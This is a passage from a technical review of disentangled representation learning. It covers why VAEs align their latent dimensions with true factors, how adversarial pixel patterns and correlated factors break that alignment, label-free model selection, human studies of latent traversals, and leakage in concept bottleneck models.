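If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, the code holds the same information, but the error becomes 30.5σ<sub>x</sub>² + 22.5σ<sub>y</sub>², which can be no lower than 52.4*P*. Both new dimensions have a large effect on the output, so the encoder no longer has an unimportant one that it can encode less precisely. Training therefore favours axes turned only slightly from the original ones, for which the error is 23.2*P* and the two columns of the decoder's Jacobian are exactly perpendicular.

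The same holds with more dimensions. For a given penalty, the lowest possible error grows with the product of the lengths of the Jacobian's columns. Rotating the code changes this product, which is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. Rolínek and colleagues prove this for nonlinear decoders by approximating the decoder with a linear one near each image. They assume that each dimension is either precise or unused. An approximation based on this assumption stayed accurate for more than 90% of training in all their tests.

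The result resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the data varies most. A VAE does something similar near each image, so its dimensions tend to line up with the factors if the factors change the pixels in perpendicular directions and by different amounts. The "accident" in the title is that people gave each dimension its own σ mainly to make the computation easy.

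Two experiments tested whether disentanglement would suffer without the VAE's independent Gaussian noise in each dimension. Rolínek and colleagues let the noise be correlated across dimensions, which makes all rotations equally good again, and the β-VAE's average disentanglement score on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12. Simon and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with a more flexible distribution generated by a normalising flow. Over ten seeds, average DCI disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. More flexible noise should help the codes match the prior, so if disentanglement depended only on making the codes independent, the scores should have risen.

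Simon and colleagues also cite a 2022 proof by Reizinger and colleagues that starts from the encoder. Separate noise for each dimension makes the rows of the encoder's Jacobian perpendicular. When there is little noise, the decoder approximately inverts the encoder, so the columns of the decoder's Jacobian become perpendicular too. As a side effect, a VAE roughly meets the right-angle condition that the theorems in the previous section require.

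The effect disappears when two factors matter equally to the reconstruction. In *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*, Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023) trained 50 ordinary VAEs on images that varied only in the horizontal and vertical position of a circle. They showed the codes with the best, fifth-best and tenth-best MIG, and all three were rotated relative to the true axes.

One remedy is to restrict each dimension of the code to a fixed number of evenly spaced values. The possible codes then form a grid, which doesn't match itself when rotated by 45 degrees. Combined with the FactorVAE penalty, this raised the median MIG from 0.35 to 0.42 on Shapes3D and from 0.11 to 0.31 on MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm. On SmallNORB, the median fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.23.

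### The same factors in altered images

If VAEs separate the factors because the factors happen to match the directions of greatest variation in the pixels, a small change to the pixels should be enough to make them fail. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) tested this on dSprites and Shapes3D.

1. They trained β-VAEs with different seeds and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled, according to MIG.
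2. They trained another network to produce a faint pattern for each image from its factors. Its objective was to make the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
3. They added these patterns to the whole dataset and trained new models on it from scratch.

The pattern could change a pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D, on a scale from 0 to 1. It left the factors and their combinations unchanged. The control used random noise of the same maximum size. The table shows the average MIG over ten seeds.

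| Method | Shapes3D | Altered | With noise | dSprites | Altered | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On the altered Shapes3D images, the β-VAE was hardly better than a plain autoencoder, which scored 0.06 on the original images, while random noise did not lower scores. The dSprites results are less clear, because random noise also lowered most scores and reduced FactorVAE's more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images differ so little that noise can hide the weaker factors, such as orientation.

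The last two methods in the table also use the order of observations in time. SlowVAE has a proof of identifiability, yet its score fell with the rest, which suggests that much of its success in practice depended on the same match between factors and pixels. PCL (permutation contrastive learning) is not a VAE, and the alterations had no clear effect on it. The altered images therefore still contained enough information to recover the factors about as well as before, at least for a method that uses their order.

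Retuning the VAEs didn't help much. Raising the regularisation strength restored some of the lost MIG, but only in models that had begun to leave too few dimensions active to represent all the factors.

Zietlow and colleagues designed the patterns to defeat VAEs, and they leave open whether natural images would defeat them too. The experiment does show that a high benchmark score can depend on a match between the method and the way the benchmark's images happen to vary. Before trusting the same method on chest X-rays, for example, one would need some reason to think that the factors a doctor cares about also account for most of the variation in the pixels.

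### Choosing a run without labels

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed a way to recognise good runs without labels by comparing the runs with one another. They assume that disentangled codes for a dataset are all similar, while entangled codes differ from one another. The argument about perpendicular directions gives them a reason to expect this of VAEs.

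Unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR) encodes the same images with two models trained by the same method from different seeds. It then measures how similar each dimension of one code is to each dimension of the other, ignoring order and sign. The pair gets a high score if every informative dimension in one model closely matches a single dimension in the other. A model's final score is the median over its comparisons with other models.

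Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, using six methods, six strengths and 50 seeds on each of three datasets. On the two datasets with factor labels, they found an average correlation of 0.54 between UDR's rankings and those from four label-based scores, or 0.60 when they compared runs across all strengths. The label-based scores agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.67. Using five comparisons per model instead of 45 lowered the correlation only modestly in one test, from 0.61 to 0.51.

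That improves on the label-free quantities that Locatello and colleagues tried, so UDR is a sensible way to discard bad runs. Unlike scores such as MIG, it also doesn't lower a model's score for encoding colour as hue and saturation when the labels use red, green and blue.

UDR has limits, several of which Duan and colleagues point out themselves. It cannot find a single good run among many bad ones, because no other run would match it. It doesn't penalise a code for leaving out factors, and such codes often score higher than complete ones.

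A more basic problem is that runs can agree on a code that mixes factors. The patterns that Zietlow and colleagues added favour one entangled code. If most runs on the altered images converged on that code, UDR would rank them highly. Duan and colleagues limit their assumption to "non-adversarial" datasets, but someone with unlabelled data can't directly check whether their dataset qualifies. Agreement among runs is good evidence that a dimension will reappear after retraining, but weaker evidence that it follows one factor.

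Friede and colleagues use another label-free criterion for their discrete codes, selecting the models whose loss changes least when every dimension is rounded to its nearest allowed value. On dSprites this gave a MIG of 0.40, against a median of 0.22 over all runs. On Shapes3D it gave 0.40, against a median of 0.42, and they acknowledge that the criterion doesn't correlate strongly with disentanglement. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022), which proposes a further method, still called model selection without labels an open problem.

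### Results from 2025 and 2026

The standard VAEs still depend on the seed as much as they did before. Simon and colleagues retrained three of them for their 2026 paper, with ten seeds each, and got the average DCI disentanglement scores below, shown with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Method | dSprites | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.53 ± 0.30 |
| FactorVAE | 0.25 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |
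| β-TCVAE | 0.30 ± 0.09 | 0.65 ± 0.30 |

The disentanglement scores of β-TCVAE on Shapes3D have a standard deviation of 0.30 across runs, so one run can separate the factors almost completely while the next mixes most of them. On dSprites, the simplest of the benchmarks, the best average score is only 0.30.

Newer methods have better reported scores. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad, 2026) describes a method that builds a code from slots. Each slot combines a fixed random vector that identifies the slot with a second vector, taken from a learned list, that holds the value. A person would name the slot instead of a single number. Over four datasets, the method had the best overall result on five of six scores, and it beat the next-best method by roughly 5–10% on the main disentanglement scores. That average gain is small compared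 with the variation between seeds in the table above, so it matters less than reducing that variation would to someone training a single model.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.02 to 0.03 for DCI completeness, which measures how closely each factor is confined to a single component. With ten components, the averages were 0.79 on Shapes3D, 0.61 on a simulated version of MPI3D and 0.25 on Cars3D. The method seems to give consistent results on all three datasets, although those on Cars3D are poor. Informativeness on Shapes3D was 0.999, so the code contained nearly all the information about the factors even though it still spread some of them over several components.

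Papers use different scores and choose their runs differently, which makes progress hard to track precisely. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) follows the procedure of Locatello and colleagues, with ten seeds and a range of strengths for each method, and uses labels only for evaluation. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) instead reports the best of ten seeds on Shapes3D, chosen by DCI disentanglement, which requires labels. Locatello and colleagues objected to this practice in 2019 because it shows that a good run exists but doesn't help anyone find it.

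The clearest evidence on seeds comes from photographs of faces. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) train normalising flows with the right-angle penalty that Simon and colleagues used. They estimate the penalty from random samples, so training needs only about 2.5 times as much computation as an ordinary flow, which makes it practical for images. After training, they rank the dimensions by how much the images vary along each one.

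Retraining the penalized flow on CelebA with another seed reproduced up to 150 of its dimensions. Tuned β-VAEs reproduced at most 16, and ordinary flows reproduced none. This large improvement fits the theory, since the penalty removes the freedom to rotate the code. But a flow has as many dimensions as the image has pixel values, at least 2,352 here, so most of them did not reappear.

Galperin and Köthe aim only for codes that come out the same on every run. They don't claim to recover the true factors, because nobody knows what those are for photographs. Some of the stable dimensions appear to follow head pose or gaze direction, while others resemble background wave patterns with no obvious name. They interpret a dimension by looking at the images at its two extremes and the difference between them, and they describe these interpretations as tentative.

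## What looking at a dimension shows and what it misses

A dimension can appear to match its name in a traversal and still give misleading readings. Suppose a training run has nearly separated two factors, an object's size and its brightness, each uniform between 0 and 1. The learned code mixes them by rotating their Gaussian versions, as in the impossibility proof, but by only 10 degrees. When a viewer moves the first dimension from 0.18 to 0.82 and holds the second at 0.5, the object's size rises from 0.184 to 0.816 and its brightness falls from 0.56 to 0.44.

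Almost anyone looking at this dimension would name it "size", because the object grows a lot and dims only a little. The name is nearly right, since the dimension has a correlation of 0.98 with size, but it also has a correlation of −0.17 with brightness. If a probe's importances followed the squared weights of the rotation (0.97 and 0.03), the dimension's DCI disentanglement would be about 0.8, higher than the averages that standard VAEs reach on Shapes3D.

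The error matters more when somebody reads the dimension instead of moving it. If the brightness of a medium-sized object rises from 0.01 to 0.99, the "size" reading drops from 0.66 to 0.34, although the object's size stays at 0.5. An alarm meant to detect small objects by readings below 0.4 would go off for this medium-sized one once its brightness passed 0.93.

A longer traversal makes the change in brightness easier to notice. Over the usual three standard deviations on either side of the mean, brightness falls from 0.70 to 0.30. But the object also grows from about the smallest size in the dataset to about the largest, which is probably what the viewer notices.

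### Judging one dimension at a time

Whether people notice entanglement is an empirical question. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) knew of no earlier work that had compared disentanglement scores with what people understand. They recruited 90 people online and gave each of them five-dimensional codes for one of two datasets, dSprites or Sinelines. Sinelines consists of curves that add a sine wave to a straight line. Its factors are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase.

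Each dataset had three models. A plain autoencoder mixed the factors thoroughly, and a VAE separated some of them. The third, a decoder, took the true factors as its code, so it was perfectly disentangled.

In one task, participants saw an image and guessed whether its value on a hidden dimension was low, medium or high. For help, they could look at either traversals of that dimension or example images sorted into low, medium and high. They answered two questions per dimension and learned the correct answer after each.

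In the other task, participants had a slider for every dimension and tried to turn one image into another. They completed a question when the two images agreed by at least 90%, and could skip it after 30 seconds. Fifteen people did each combination of dataset and task, and everyone saw all three models. The guesses in this table come from people who saw sorted examples.

| Dataset and model | DCI disentanglement | Correct guesses about one dimension | Targets rebuilt with all dimensions |
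|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

People's guesses did not reliably separate entangled models from disentangled ones. On Sinelines, people scored 0.81 with the entangled autoencoder and 0.65 with the true factors. On dSprites with traversals, they scored 0.56 with the autoencoder, 0.73 with the VAE and 0.60 with the true factors, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests and set a very strict threshold to account for that number, and no difference in the guessing task met it. The result is evidence that this kind of test is a poor way to tell the models apart, not that entangled codes are easier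 to understand.

Participants also gave the autoencoder's dimensions and the true factors about equal ratings when asked how far each dimension "makes sense" on a scale from 1 to 5. With sorted examples, the average on Sinelines was 3.73 for both, and on dSprites it was 3.86 for the autoencoder and 3.80 for the true factors.

Three people who thought aloud during a pilot suggested why. They mostly matched pictures without working out what the dimension did, and one found that hypotheses about its meaning were irrelevant to the answer. For the autoencoder, the "high" examples sometimes looked so alike that matching was trivial. Some true factors were very hard to judge from still images. A rotation near zero looks the same as one near a full turn, and the frequency of a sine wave hardly shows when its amplitude is small. Accuracy was close to 100% for shape and scale but close to chance for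 rotation and phase.

Even the layout of the images affected how well people answered. In traversals, they struggled with questions about horizontal position because the object moved in the same direction as the row of images. They answered the same questions about vertical position almost perfectly.

People did clearly better at the rebuilding task with some models than with others. On dSprites, they completed 15% of the targets with the autoencoder and 75% with the true factors. When dimensions are mixed, using one slider to correct the size can also change the position, and using another to correct the position can change something else. People who understood the dimensions could set the sliders in a single pass, while the others moved one slider at a time and watched whether the agreement with the target went up.

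People could also succeed by trial and error, with no understanding at all. Ross and colleagues reply that trial and error should work best for models that can draw only a few different images, whereas the true-factor model of Sinelines can draw every curve and still had the highest completion rate. This answers one version of the objection well, but separate dimensions also make trial and error easier, since each slider can be set without spoiling the others. The task therefore probably measures ease of control as well as understanding.

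People noticed some entanglement when they could move the sliders themselves. One participant, using the dSprites VAE, found that one slider changed the object's size and two others moved it diagonally. But a diagonal mixes horizontal and vertical position about equally, and is much easier to spot than a 10-degree mixture of size and brightness.

### Different names for the same dimension

In another study, ten students rebuilt handwritten digits and could type a label next to each slider. Half worked with codes of five continuous dimensions and half with ten. Everyone used a plain autoencoder, a β-TCVAE and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE, which was given each digit's identity during training and had a separate control for it. The table lists labels that different participants chose for the same dimension of the smaller codes ("ccw" presumably means counterclockwise).

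| Model and dimension | Participants' labels |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 2 | "thickness" |
| β-TCVAE, 1 | "thickness"; "0-1"; "closedness"; "2-0" |
| β-TCVAE, 3 | "diagonal"; "rotate"; "4-5-3" |
| β-TCVAE, 5 | "ccw"; "6-7"; "7-6?" |
| Semi-supervised, digit control | "number"; "Digit"; "Class"; "digit" |
| Semi-supervised, 2 | "ccw"; "LR Skew"; "Rotation"; "rotate"; "skew rotate cw/ccw" |
| Semi-supervised, 5 | "left"; "Thick"; "paint black"; "line thickness/focus but white" |

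On average, only a fifth of the participants could label a given dimension of the autoencoder, but all of them labelled at least one dimension of each of the other models.

The four labels for the first β-TCVAE dimension may all accurately describe what people saw. If the dimension mixes the digit's identity with its style, one person may see a 0 turn into a 1, while another who starts from a different digit sees the strokes get thicker. In the semi-supervised model, where the digit has its own control, people agreed more closely about several of the other dimensions. Most described dimension 2 as some kind of tilt or rotation.

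Disagreement between viewers is a warning that a dimension mixes factors. Agreement is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because everyone who looked at the 10-degree example would probably write "size", even though that dimension is mixed. Viewers can also mean different things by the same word, or have trouble finding a word at all. One participant felt able to understand physically what certain β-TCVAE dimensions did but struggled to describe it.

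Ross and colleagues also gave the digit task to 105 people online, each using one model. With five continuous dimensions, people rebuilt 38% of the targets with the plain autoencoder, 40% with the VAE, 51% with InfoGAN, 62% with the β-TCVAE and 73% with the semi-supervised version. Methods built for disentanglement were easier to work with on real images, which have no list of true factors to score them against. This adds to the evidence that these methods are interpretable. The earlier evidence had come from scores and from researchers' own inspection of traversals.

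The evidence is strongest for the semi-supervised model, which used digit labels. The β-TCVAE's lead over the autoencoder is large, but with 15 people per model it doesn't meet the study's strict threshold. But the real gaps may be larger than reported, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who rebuilt none of the seven targets. They kept 88% of the people who tried the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model but only 42% of those who tried the ten-dimensional autoencoder.

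### Factors that vary together

In dSprites, every combination of factors is equally common, but this is rarely true of real data. Tall people tend to have long feet, for example, so a network trained only on images of ordinary people might store both properties in one dimension. A viewer who watched a figure grow along that dimension could easily name it "height" and overlook foot length.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, tested what happens in such cases. They trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision. The unsupervised models used the same six VAE methods as Locatello and colleagues, with six settings and five random seeds each. The team resampled standard datasets so that two chosen factors tended to rise together while the others stayed uniformly distributed. They used σ to set how far the pair could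 stray from a straight line, as a share of each factor's range. The correlation was strong at σ = 0.2 and weak at σ = 0.7.

When factors are correlated, dimensions that capture them accurately are dependent too, so they can't match the usual VAE prior, which treats dimensions as independent. A model that sampled height and foot length independently would generate too many tall people with tiny feet. Träuble and colleagues prove that a model with this prior can fit such data perfectly only if its code is entangled. This is a worse result than the impossibility theorem's, under which entangled and disentangled codes fit equally well.

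To measure mixing between factors, the researchers recorded how much each dimension contributed to predicting each factor, then deleted the weaker links one by one. The entanglement score for a pair of factors is the threshold of link strength at which the two are no longer connected through shared dimensions, so a higher score means more mixing. Each figure below is an average over 180 models.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
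|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Two joints of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The median score for the other pairs was 0.08 or 0.09 on Shapes3D, 0.13 on dSprites, and 0.15 or 0.16 on MPI3D. Strong correlation therefore had a large effect on Shapes3D and a small one on the other two datasets. Träuble and colleagues report averages rather than the number of models that mixed the pair, but they say two mixed dimensions were typical on Shapes3D at σ = 0.2 and 0.4.

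In traversals of the Shapes3D model with the highest DCI disentanglement out of the 180 trained at σ = 0.2, two dimensions mixed size with viewing angle. One followed the main trend in the data, so both factors changed together as they usually did in training. The other followed the smaller variation at right angles to that trend. In such models, a full traversal of this second dimension often produced only combinations that were common in training, so neither factor changed much. A viewer might take it for a minor dimension and not name it.

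Traversals were more informative here than most of the usual scores. Averaged over all the factors, the scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger. When Träuble and colleagues computed them on the correlated pair alone, only DCI clearly tracked the problem. But traversals have limits too. Those of the best model at σ = 0.7 showed no mixture, even though the average entanglement score at that strength was still 0.13, compared with 0.09 for other pairs.

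The mixed codes still contained both factors. The model trained at σ = 0.2 could reconstruct objects whose combination of size and viewing angle never occurred in training, and the codes for these objects continued the regular grid formed by the training examples. The axes were not aligned with size and viewing angle, which a few labels can correct. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted size and viewing angle from the two mixed dimensions, then replaced those dimensions with the predictions.

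With just 100 labelled images, the average entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. At σ = 0.2, where the correlation is strong, even 10,000 labels lowered the score only to 0.15, still about twice that of an ordinary pair.

The linear version also fails when other dimensions are part of the mixture, or when a factor such as colour has no natural order. A small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score for object colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16. The repaired dimensions are predictions trained to match a label, and such predictions can carry extra information, a problem known as leakage.

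The other remedy was to train on pairs of images that differ in a single factor, without recording which one, as Locatello, Poole and colleagues had done. Träuble and colleagues kept the correlation intact within these pairs, so size could change only slightly while the viewing angle stayed fixed. Even so, β-VAEs trained this way often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation was. Pairs that show a small change in one factor seem to be much more useful for training than a large collection of unrelated images.

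### What a dimension moves and what moves it

A traversal shows which factors change when a dimension changes. Someone who monitors the dimension needs to know which factors make its reading change. For a rotation such as the 10-degree example, the amount of mixing is the same in both cases, but for other mixtures the two can differ completely.

Suppose a code consists of

$$z_1 = \text{size} + 0.5 \times \text{brightness}, \qquad z_2 = \text{brightness}.$$

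Raising *z*<sub>1</sub> by 1 while *z*<sub>2</sub> stays fixed increases the size by 1 and leaves the brightness unchanged. Raising *z*<sub>2</sub> by 1 while *z*<sub>1</sub> stays fixed increases the brightness by 1 but also reduces the size by 0.5. As measurements of an image, however, *z*<sub>2</sub> gives the brightness exactly, while *z*<sub>1</sub> changes with the brightness even when the size is fixed. A careful viewer who saw only the traversals would trust the name "size" for *z*<sub>1</sub> and doubt the name "brightness" for *z*<sub>2</sub>, although *z*<sub>2</sub> is the more accurate measurement.

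This can happen naturally with correlated factors. If size and brightness both have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.5, then *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are uncorrelated. If the factors are also jointly Gaussian, the two dimensions are independent, as they are under the usual VAE prior.

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, describe a way to measure both directions when the code is roughly a linear function of the factors. They start from one image, change a single factor, encode the new image and record how the code moves. Repeating this for every factor gives the columns of a matrix *D*. They call its inverse the linear entanglement matrix. For the code above,

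$$D=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column of *D*<sup>−1</sup> lists how much every factor changes in the traversal of one dimension. The first column is (1, 0), so traversing the first dimension changes only the first factor. Each row of *D* lists how strongly every factor affects one dimension's reading. The first row is (1, 0.5), so the second factor also affects the first dimension's reading, half as strongly as the first factor does. Anyone who plans to monitor a dimension should therefore check its row in *D* as well as its traversal. Both matrices require images in which only one factor changes, so they are easy to compute for Shapes3D but not for ordinary photographs.

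Leemann and colleagues applied the matrix to a β-TCVAE trained on Shapes3D images in which floor and background colour were correlated. Both the matrix and the traversals showed that the dimensions mixed the two colours. The researchers then separated the colours with their own method, which adjusts the axes of a trained encoder without using labels.

The method looks for directions in the code that respond to separate sets of pixels. Like the simplest condition of Matthes and colleagues, it assumes that different factors affect different pixels in each image, and it allows the factors to be strongly correlated.

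The code must also be a linear mixture of the factors, and it must not change when the image changes in a way that no factor could produce. A direction that mixed two factors would then have to share pixels with another direction, so each direction the method finds follows exactly one factor.

A second version allows factors to affect the same pixels as long as their effects are at right angles, a condition Gresele and colleagues proposed. It also requires two images between which the strengths of the factors' effects change in different proportions. Leemann and colleagues illustrate why with a sky divided into left and right halves. If both halves always affect the image equally strongly, dividing the sky into upper and lower halves would satisfy the right-angle condition just as well.

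They tested both versions on four types of VAE, each trained on Shapes3D with one of three pairs of factors correlated. In 11 of the 12 cases, the better version had a higher average DCI score than the VAE's own dimensions, PCA and linear ICA. The largest gain was from 0.50 to 0.64. The exception was a FactorVAE trained with orientation and size correlated, whose own dimensions scored 0.71 while the better version scored 0.60.

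On photographs of a robot arm, the new directions were best in 7 of the 12 cases, and no average exceeded 0.39. The VAEs' reconstructions of the arm were blurry, so the codes may have held too little information about it for any choice of axes to help.

The pixel condition isn't always the better assumption. When Leemann and colleagues analysed the code of an image classifier trained on uncorrelated factors, linear ICA scored 0.65 and their first version scored 0.37. They acknowledge that real images seldom strictly meet their conditions. Without labels, a person would have to judge from the images alone whether the factors are closer to being independent or to affecting separate pixels.

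### Changing, decoding and encoding again

A model's own encoder can provide a check that needs no labels. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, take a code, replace the value of one dimension with a random one, decode the result into an image and encode that image again. They compare the outcome with what comes back when they decode and encode the original code. If *h* stands for decoding followed by encoding, the response of dimension *k* to a change in dimension *j* is

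$$M_{jk} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h_k(\tilde z)-h_k(z))^2\big]},$$

where the changed code *z̃* differs from *z* only in dimension *j*.

If the round trip preserves a dimension exactly, the dimension's response to its own changes is 1, because the squared difference between two independent draws from a standard Gaussian averages 2. If the decoder ignores the dimension, the response is 0, and the dimension doesn't need a name. If *M*<sub>jk</sub> is large for two different dimensions, changing one also changes the reading of the other.

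This can happen when a traversal produces a code that no real image has. Suppose a model stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and an image has the code (0.6, 0.8). Changing the first number to 0 gives (0, 0.8), which doesn't correspond to any angle. If the decoder draws the nearest possible angle, the encoder returns (0, 1), so the second number has risen from 0.8 to 1 even though the traversal was supposed to hold it fixed. Leeb and colleagues suggest treating two dimensions that respond to each other in this way as a single variable, so it would be a mistake to name them separately.

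In a β-VAE with 24 dimensions trained on Shapes3D, changing dimension 20 clearly affected dimension 4, but not the other way round. An importance measure of the kind used in DCI linked both dimensions to the object's scale. Using labelled images that differed in only one factor, Leeb and colleagues found that dimension 20 was the main dimension controlling scale and that it also affected the object's shape through dimension 4. The name "scale" would therefore be incomplete for dimension 20 and wrong for dimension 4, which correlated with scale but did not control it.

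The label-free version is seriously limited because it only compares the model with itself. In the 10-degree example, moving the first dimension makes the decoder draw a larger and slightly dimmer object. An encoder that exactly reverses the decoder then returns the new value of the first dimension and the old value of the second. The response matrix is the same as for a perfectly disentangled code, and would be even if the rotation were 45 degrees. The check can find dimensions that interfere with one another or have no effect, but detecting mixed factors when the encoder reverses the decoder requires labels, as in the second half of the analysis by Leeb and colleagues.

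### Letting a program assign the names

When a dataset has labels, a program can match dimensions to factors without anyone looking at a traversal. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) presents such a procedure for models of video, audio and other sequences. In these models, one factor often occupies several dimensions, and researchers have usually had to work out by hand which ones.

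The faster of the procedure's two versions trains a classifier to predict each factor from the code, then names the dimensions the classifier relies on most after that factor. The slower version swaps a group of dimensions between two examples, decodes the results and uses another model to identify which factor changed. It can find groups of dimensions that matter only in combination, which varying one dimension at a time would miss.

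On one existing model, automatic assignment did slightly better than manual assignment. With automatic assignment, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.70 on a test that swaps individual factors between examples, and from 0.67 to 0.71 on a test that replaces them with new samples. These small gains suggest that inspection by hand adds little accuracy despite the extra work, at least when labels are available. Results from a single model don't show that people are generally bad at the task.

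Automatic naming doesn't make a dimension any purer. In the 10-degree example, a program would choose "size" for the first dimension just as a person would, because size is by far the best match. But the program can also print the dimension's weight on brightness, which a viewer could easily overlook.

The best match can also be a poor one. Leemann and colleagues found 30 directions in the code of a bird classifier and paired each with whichever of 312 annotated attributes had the highest rank correlation. One direction ran from black birds to white ones and matched "primary color: white", which is plausible, but this method names every direction, even those that resemble nothing on the list. It also can't reveal a factor that the list leaves out. If the labels in the 10-degree example covered size but not brightness, the program would report only a correlation of 0.98 with size.

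## Dimensions trained to match a name

Most of the codes described so far got their names after training. The obvious remedy is to choose the names first, label some examples, and train one dimension to predict each label. The training target then determines which dimension is "size", so nobody has to work it out from traversals.

### How far a hundred labels go

Even a small number of labels helps. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained about 52,000 models on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D. Nearly all of the models could learn from many unlabelled images, plus the true factors for only 100 images (about 0.01% of dSprites) or 1,000 images.

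The labels can be used to pick a good run. Locatello and colleagues trained 36 VAEs per method without labels, computed MIG or DCI disentanglement on the labelled images, and kept the model with the highest score. On dSprites, even with only 100 labels, the resulting ranking of models was much like the rankings most of the usual scores gave with 10,000. The researchers point out that choosing a run by looking at its traversals is also supervision, and they prefer to make that supervision explicit.

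Labels can also enter the training itself. Each factor's value *v*<sub>i</sub> is first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the objective then gains the penalty

$$-\sum_i \big[v_i \log s(\mu_i) + (1-v_i)\log(1-s(\mu_i))\big].$$

Here μ<sub>i</sub> is the encoder's mean for dimension *i*, and *s* is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is lowest when *s*(μ<sub>i</sub>) equals *v*<sub>i</sub>, so it assigns dimension *i* to factor *i*. With 100 labelled images, this approach beat selection alone in 70.5% of trials. Each trial used a randomly drawn dataset and score.

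Coarse or noisy labels did little harm. Training on labels still won 64.8% of trials when each factor had at most five values, and 67.5% when every label had a 10% chance of being random. But when only two of the factors had labels, the advantage disappeared (50.0%), and the win rate rose to 62.6% only with 1,000 labelled images. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling many factors roughly instead of a few precisely.

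Listing everything that varies is easy enough for dSprites, but nobody can do it for a set of photographs. A list of names usually covers only the factors somebody cares about, so it matters a lot what happens to the others.

### The concept bottleneck model

The standard design for testing this is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its first network maps an input to a list of numbers, one for each named concept, and its second network maps that list to an answer. For photographs of birds, the concepts might be "red plumage" and "pointed beak", and the answer is the species. The second network receives only the list, so the named numbers are an interface in the sense used here, and a person can read them or correct a wrong one by hand.

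People usually label each concept yes or no, but the first network outputs a graded confidence, such as 0.9 for "red plumage". There are several ways to train the two networks. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the confidences of an already trained first network. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to reduce the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ is a weight the designer chooses.

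Joint training rewards the first network for passing on any information that improves the answer, even information that belongs to no named concept. Margeloiu and colleagues found this leakage in 2021 and suggested training the first network without reference to the answer. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tested that suggestion and two others.

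### Experiments with missing concepts

Mahinpei and colleagues first trained a network on handwritten digits to answer two questions, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", after removing every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test images. The correct answer to both questions was therefore always no. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two confidences. It reached 69% accuracy, although 50% would be expected because odd and even digits were equally common.

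These names were arguably empty from the start, because every label was "no" and training would have been identical with any other names. But leakage also appeared when every concept had plenty of examples. In a synthetic dataset, each point belonged to one of three concepts, and the true concept labels predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. The first network identified the concept correctly for 87.0% of points, but a second network using its outputs got 95.9% of the answers right. A network given the original data got 99.3%, so the bottleneck had let most of the data through.

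The next experiment left out a concept that the task needed. Each example came from three independent random numbers, and the concepts were whether each number was positive. The answer was yes if at least two of the numbers were positive. The researchers named and labelled only two of the three concepts and trained both networks jointly.

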